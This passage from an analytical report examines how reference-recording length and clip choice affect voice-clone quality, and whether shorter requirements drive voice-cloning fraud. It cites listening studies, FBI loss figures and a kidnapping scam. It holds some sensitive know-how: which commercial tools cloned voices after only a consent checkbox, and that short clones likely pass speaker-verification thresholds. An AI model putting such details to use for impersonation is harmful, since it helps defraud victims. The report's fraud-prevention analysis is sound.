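Listeners also rated 100 test sentences for how closely their rhythm and intonation matched the real recording, on a scale of 1 to 5. Three people rated each one.

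| System and speech from the target | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, 10 seconds | 2.94 | 3.13 |
| Qwen3-TTS fine-tuned on each speaker, about 1.7 hours on average | 3.47 | 3.27 |
| LPTTS before its final training stage, 10 minutes | 3.24 | 3.20 |
| LPTTS, 10 minutes | 3.53 | 3.53 |

With ten minutes of speech and no fine-tuning, LPTTS did at least as well as a model fine-tuned on more than an hour and a half. But the length of the recording can't explain all of its lead over the ten-second version. Before its final training stage, LPTTS scored only slightly higher than the ten-second version in English, even with the same ten minutes of speech. In that final stage, it learned from a model fine-tuned on one expressive speaker. A system has to learn how to use a long recording, and some of the final improvement may come from the extra training itself. The test that varied only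 the length is better evidence, though it relied on software measurements.

### Which seconds of the recording

A longer recording also gives the user more clips to choose from. Turetzky and Adi trained a small network on the results of earlier clips to rank clips by their sound alone. On 400 new recordings, its choices lowered the word error rate by 32 per cent for Qwen3-TTS and 43 per cent for F5-TTS, compared with random clips. The drop for Qwen3-TTS was 1.4 percentage points, while lengthening a random clip from three seconds to ten lowered the rate by only 0.3 points. The choice of clip therefore affected the clarity of Qwen3-TTS's speech more than the clip's length did.

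Listeners may seldom notice the difference. Seven people compared 72 pairs of sentences, one from the clip the network chose and the other from the clip that software rated most natural. They found no overall difference in clarity. In 44 of the pairs, neither sentence contained an error.

The clips chosen by the network did not make the voices more similar to their targets. Turetzky and Adi did increase similarity with a slower method, in which they generated test sentences from every clip and kept the clip with the best results. For three-second clips with Qwen3-TTS, this raised the average similarity score from 0.556 to 0.633. The best three-second clips beat the average five-second clip and came close to the average ten-second one. But they were chosen from a 30-second stretch of speech, so the method doesn't help a user who has only three seconds.

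The choice of clip also complicates some tests of length. *Zero-Shot TTS with Enhanced Audio Prompts* (Giraldo, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues, 2026) compared the shortest and longest available recordings of each speaker, which averaged 5.5 and 7.7 seconds. The longer ones raised the similarity score of F5-TTS from 0.24 to 0.35. For StyleTTS2, another open system, they raised it from 0.14 to 0.19 and cut the word error rate from 49 to 21 per cent. The gain for F5-TTS is almost as large as the one Turetzky and Adi found between three and ten seconds. But some of the gain in the 2026 paper may not be due to length, because it compared different recordings rather than shorter and longer cuts of the same one.

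Noise can undo the benefit of a longer clip. When the background noise was only 12 decibels quieter than the voice, Alania-2 skipped between 29 and 49 per cent of the words. In a test by its developers, the cleanest 20 seconds of a recording gave a similarity score of 0.672, compared with 0.637 for the first 20 seconds.

Cleaning up a noisy clip with software can make the clone sound less like the speaker. Giraldo and colleagues found that it raised the predicted audio quality of F5-TTS's output from 3.51 to 3.89 out of 5 but lowered speaker similarity from 0.35 to 0.28. The software may remove detail from the voice along with the noise. The clones made from noisy clips may also have scored higher on similarity partly because they reproduced the sound of the original recording. In tests of the text-to-audio-video system, cleaning helped with noisy amateur recordings but could slightly harm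 studio ones.

### Recommended lengths and good-enough copies

Vendors differ in how much they tell customers about the benefit of longer recordings. Mistral gives only a minimum length in its Voxtral documentation. PatientDesk recommends 20 to 30 seconds, about seven to ten times its minimum, based on its own length test.

Defenders of the three-second figure can reply that a copy may be good enough long before it stops improving. For example, before PatientDesk fine-tunes a clone, the customer must read a random sentence aloud. Software compares the voice with the uploaded recordings, and a score of 0.45 passes. In tests with 13 people, that threshold rejected 0.5 per cent of genuine readings and accepted 0.45 per cent of pairs from different speakers. Zero-shot clones made from five seconds of speech averaged 0.56 in the company's length test. If both scores come from the same kind of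 speaker embedding, as seems likely, a typical five-second clone would already pass the voice comparison, though PatientDesk blocks its own service from generating the sentence the customer must read.

The listening tests support the same reply. Clones that VALL-E made from three seconds of speech scored almost as high as real recordings on LibriSpeech, and MambaVoiceCloning gained only 0.16 points when its clips grew from two seconds to eight. Listeners noticed the better rhythm and intonation of LPTTS, but they were comparing each sentence with a real recording of the same person saying the same words. Outside a laboratory, people can usually compare a clone only with their memory of the voice, so they may miss much of what a longer recording adds.

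## Whether shorter recordings mean more fraud

Warnings about voice fraud often treat the three-second figure as a measure of danger, on the grounds that criminals could copy anyone with a voicemail greeting or a short clip online. A deepfake researcher wrote in Fortune (2025) that "a few seconds of audio now suffice to generate a convincing clone", and that this is already fuelling large-scale fraud. The US Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) concludes that a familiar voice no longer proves who is calling.

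The opposing argument is that recording length stopped limiting fraud once a minute of speech was enough to clone a voice, because so many people had already put that much online. On this view, the amount of fraud now depends on who can use the tools, how persuasive the caller's story is and how easily the victim can send money.

A criminal who uses a cloned voice has to find a recording, make a convincing copy, deceive someone with it and collect the money. Being able to clone a voice from a shorter recording can increase fraud only by making at least one of those steps easier.

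### Whose voices are within reach

The security company McAfee commissioned a survey of 7,054 adults in seven countries in April 2023. According to McAfee's *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023), 53 per cent of them share their voice online at least once a week. The figure was 52 per cent in the United States and 86 per cent in India.

People who post every week soon have more than a minute of speech online. A tool that needs a minute can clone their voices, so the drop to three seconds barely increased their exposure. The drop newly exposed people whose only accessible speech lasts between a few seconds and a minute, such as someone with a voicemail greeting and no public videos. McAfee's survey can't show how large this group is, because it asked how often people share their voices, not how long the recordings are.

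A lower requirement may also save criminals effort, because someone imitating hundreds of people can use the first clean clip of each instead of searching for a longer one.

### McAfee's 85 per cent match

McAfee's claim that a three-second clip produced a clone with an 85 per cent match to the speaker is the best-known link between short recordings and fraud. News outlets still repeat it. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) presents it as the result of McAfee's tests, and Entrepreneur restated the match as "85% accuracy".

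McAfee's report describes how company researchers used a free tool to copy one colleague's voice from "three to four seconds" of speech. McAfee's blog post *Artificial Imposters* shortened this to "just three seconds". The researchers judged the likeness themselves, considering pace, rhythm and breathing as well as the sound of the voice. They rated a likeness below 60 per cent as low, 60 to 85 per cent as medium, and 85 per cent or more as high.

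The report calls the 85 per cent an estimate and doesn't give a formula or describe a listening test. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the clone would fool 85 per cent of people, and it can't be compared with a speaker similarity score. McAfee also says that 70 per cent of people doubted they could tell a clone from a loved one's real voice, but that figure comes from a survey question, not a listening test.

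The same researchers got better copies when they used more speech, such as 100 recorded prompts, and further training raised their estimate to 95 per cent. They found people with an unusual pace or rhythm harder to copy.

### What listening tests show

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested whether people mistake a voice clone for the person it imitates. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with the commercial service ElevenLabs, using two recordings of each person. They don't give the length of those recordings, but the clips in their listening tests averaged 5.4 seconds. If the recordings were about that long, each clone was made from about 11 seconds of speech.

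In one test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not mention AI. The typical listener answered "same" for 83 per cent of pairs that combined a real clip with a clone of the same person, compared with 100 per cent of pairs of real clips from one person and 11 per cent of pairs from two people with similar voices. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing impersonation, and it suggests that a short sample can produce a copy that most strangers accept.

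A second group of 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used far more speech, about four minutes for each of 40 clones. Their 50 listeners judged whether each voice sounded human, not whether it sounded like a particular person, and could not reliably tell the clones from real people. The researchers removed breaths and background noise from both kinds of recording, which may have made the real voices sound less human. The study is often cited in discussions of how easy cloning has become, but it does not test the three-second claim.

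The largest recent study, Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), covers 138 speech systems. It compares 35,532 judgments from an online game with results from 2021. Listeners were about as good at spotting fakes as before, but they had become more suspicious of all speech and recognised only 64 per cent of real recordings as real, down from 73 per cent.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the opening lines of scam calls about banking, tax and prizes. Real people recorded half the clips, and stock AI voices read the rest.

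| Study | Listeners | Speech used for each clone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, same person or not | 304 | Two clips, length not given | Typical listener accepted 83% of clones as the real person |
| Barrington and colleagues, real or AI | 300 | Two clips, length not given | 61% of clones and 67% of real voices identified |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | About 4 minutes | 58% of clones and 62% of real voices judged human |
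| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | Not given | 71% of fakes and 64% of real voices identified |
| Bhatti and colleagues | 22 | None (stock voices) | 37.5% of answers correct |

None of these studies cloned the same people's voices from both short and long recordings, so they can't show whether longer recordings would have deceived more listeners. Bhatti and colleagues' results come from a very small group, but they also point to a kind of fraud in which the recording's length doesn't matter. A caller pretending to be from a bank needs a believable voice but doesn't need to sound like a particular person.

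### Listeners who know the voice

The listeners in those studies mostly heard strangers' voices, but a parent who gets a call for help knows the child's voice well. There is less research on familiar voices, and its results are mixed.

CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, found in preliminary results from 120 people that knowing a speaker did not help them recognise a fake voice and may have made them worse at it. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* suggests that people who know the speaker judge clones more critically. Its researchers cloned the voices of pairs of friends, then asked 47 of these people and 47 strangers to rate clones and real recordings for qualities such as trustworthiness. Strangers tended to prefer the clones. Friends rated the clones the same as the recordings or lower, and gave higher ratings to clones that sounded more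 like the person.

The two results are compatible, because someone can find a voice slightly less trustworthy and still believe it is their friend. But the second result gives some support to the idea that length matters, because longer recordings generally give closer copies and people who know the speaker seem to respond to how close the copy is.

*You Creep! It Really Worked! (2025)* comes closest to a real scam. Its researchers staged phone calls for seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloning one person's voice and making the call appear to come from that person's number. Those who took the calls found the combination highly persuasive. The study can't show how much the voice and the number each contributed, because the calls used both together.

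Telephone calls probably make short recordings more useful to criminals. Ordinary phone lines remove some of the detail in a voice, which may hide flaws in a poor copy. Barrington and colleagues also point out that their listeners were concentrating on the voice, while people taking a real call may focus on it less.

### Software that checks voices

A few extra seconds of reference audio should matter most for fooling speaker verification, because the software accepts any voice that scores above a threshold and longer reference audio tends to raise a clone's score. Google's 2018 cloning system was an exception, as its scores improved little beyond two seconds of audio.

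Baidu's clones usually passed with about half a minute of speech, and clones from the Turkish system Alania-2 would probably pass its developer's own check with five seconds. These are developers' laboratory results, and they don't measure how often fraudsters use clones to get into real bank accounts.

A bank can add software that looks for signs of synthetic speech, regardless of whose voice is being imitated. The detector that Müller and Choong tested alongside human listeners was right 94.5 per cent of the time. But it caught only 83.7 per cent of fakes from the family of systems that includes VALL-E, and the researchers warn that such detectors do poorly with systems they were not trained on. It is unclear whether longer reference audio would help a clone evade detection.

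### From a believed voice to a payment

In May 2026, a man called Deborah Del Mastro in Martinez, California, and said a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. Del Mastro then heard what sounded like her daughter crying and apologising. Arshad recounts that the caller kept her on the phone for five hours while she wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places, though her daughter had been at work all day.

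The article's headline states as fact that AI was used, but the evidence given is that Del Mastro recognised the voice. The article reports a police investigation and no forensic finding. Cloning is plausible, but the voice could also have been an actor's. McAfee describes family-emergency calls as an updated version of an old scam. A frightened parent who hears a few seconds of crying has little to compare with their memory of the child's voice.

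The caller also used methods that don't depend on the voice. He ordered Del Mastro not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and told her to leave the house at once. McAfee itself says that "a near-perfect match may not even be required", because people trying to help a relative take mental shortcuts. If so, scammers would gain little from using a longer recording to make a better copy, and they wouldn't need a very advanced tool.

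An experiment from before the recent wave of cloning shows how much parts of a call other than the voice can matter. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues ran ten versions of a telephone scam on 3,000 people at a university, without warning them. They found that a falsified caller ID significantly increased the number who gave away their Social Security number.

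### What the fraud figures count

The FBI first separated AI-related fraud from other internet crime in its figures for 2025. It counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. The breakdown below combines figures from PPC Land, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* and SecureWorld, a cybersecurity news site.

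| Losses reported to the FBI, 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion |
| Complaints that refer to AI | $893 million |
| AI-related investment scams | $632 million |
| AI-related romance scams | $19 million |
| Distress scams that imitate a relative or friend | Just over $5 million |

Distress scams are the closest category to a count of voice-cloning fraud, and they account for less than 1 per cent of the AI-related losses. The category relies on victims' reports, and most victims can't know whether a voice was cloned. Cloned voices may also have been used in the investment and romance scams.

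The FBI says its AI figures may be too low. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, estimates that older adults' true fraud losses in 2024 may have been as high as $81.5 billion, compared with $2.4 billion reported. If victims under-report distress scams to the same extent, the $5 million in reported losses would become about $170 million. This rough upper figure is less than 1 per cent of all internet crime losses reported to the FBI.

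The Senate Aging Committee and AARP, an American organisation for older people, cite FTC figures that group losses by age or type of scam. The agency's largest category in 2025 was investment scams, at $7.9 billion. These totals can't show whether cloned voices caused more fraud, let alone whether shorter recordings did.

Surveys suggest that AI scams are much more common than the number of complaints implies. Arshad cites a Gallup survey in which 12 per cent of reported scams involved AI or a deepfake. In McAfee's 2023 survey, 14 per cent of Americans said an AI voice scam had happened to them, which would be more than 30 million adults. That is hard to reconcile with only 22,364 AI-related complaints of all kinds two years later, even allowing for heavy under-reporting.

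The best evidence of growth is an analysis by Microsoft's AI for Good Lab of 531,000 fraud reports, described by AARP. Scams that victims identified as AI-enabled increased 20-fold from 2023 to 2025. But by April 2023 McAfee had already found a free tool that worked from three to four seconds of speech, and developers were still advertising three seconds in 2026. The requirement hardly changed while reports multiplied, so shorter recordings can't be the main reason for the increase. More likely causes are better copies from the same few seconds, wider use of the tools and greater public awareness.

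The AARP article also quotes a security executive, Balasubramaniyan, who says cloning a voice for a scam took 20 hours of recordings "eight years ago" and takes three seconds now. This exaggerates the change, since Google and Baidu were already cloning voices from a few seconds of speech in 2018. He also says his team had been listening in on a West African scam call centre for years when, in 2024, AI voices replaced 12 employees whose voices the team knew. The criminals were using AI to save labour, which doesn't require a recording of anyone's relative.

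### Who can use the tools

Being able to clone a voice from a short recording helps criminals only if they can get a tool that does it. Arshad summarises a March 2025 review of six voice cloning products by the American consumer group Consumer Reports. The group's researchers could clone a voice from publicly available audio with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo after ticking a box to say they had the right to do so. Descript and Resemble AI had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder.

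The fake call from President Biden before New Hampshire's primary election in January 2024 is an example of what people can do with easy access to voice cloning. Barrington and colleagues recount that a magician made it with ElevenLabs for a fee of $150. Hours of Biden's speeches were available, so it made no difference how little recorded speech the tool needed.

A spoken consent check like PatientDesk's can stop someone whether they have three seconds of stolen speech or an hour. Such checks are worth having on commercial products because those products make the most convincing fakes. Listeners in Müller and Choong's study caught 61 per cent of the commercial fakes, compared with 77 per cent of those from the group of open and research systems that includes F5-TTS.

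Developers who publish their models can't check each user, but they can hold back part of the software, as Mistral did with Voxtral TTS. The public version lacks the encoder that turns reference audio into a form the model can use, according to documentation from vLLM, a project that makes software for running AI models. That version speaks in preset voices and returns an error if a user supplies a recording to clone.

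This limits misuse of Voxtral more effectively than a longer minimum recording would. It probably has little effect on fraud overall, because criminals can use Qwen3-TTS, Chatterbox or F5-TTS, which are openly available with cloning included.

Controls on payments don't depend on which tool a criminal used. The Senate Aging Committee describes an FBI programme, Operation Level Up, that uses complaints to identify victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud and contacts them before they send more money. By the end of 2025 it had reached more than 8,100 people, 77 per cent of whom did not know they were being cheated, and had saved them an estimated $511 million. The programme targets a different kind of scam, but it shows that investigators can prevent large losses without judging whether a voice is real.

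### Data that would settle the question

An experiment could test whether the length of a recording affects how often a voice clone deceives people. Researchers would clone the same people's voices from 3, 10 and 60 seconds and several minutes of speech, play the clones over the telephone to relatives who were not expecting a fake, and count how many agreed to a request. Some relatives would instead hear a stranger read the same script, since a good story might persuade them without a cloned voice.

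Measuring the effect on losses would require better records of real cases. Police and banks would have to note whether an expert confirmed the cloning, which recording the criminal used, how long it was, and how much other speech by the person imitated was available. If nearly everyone criminals imitated had more than a minute of speech online, the fall in the length needed to three seconds would have added few victims.
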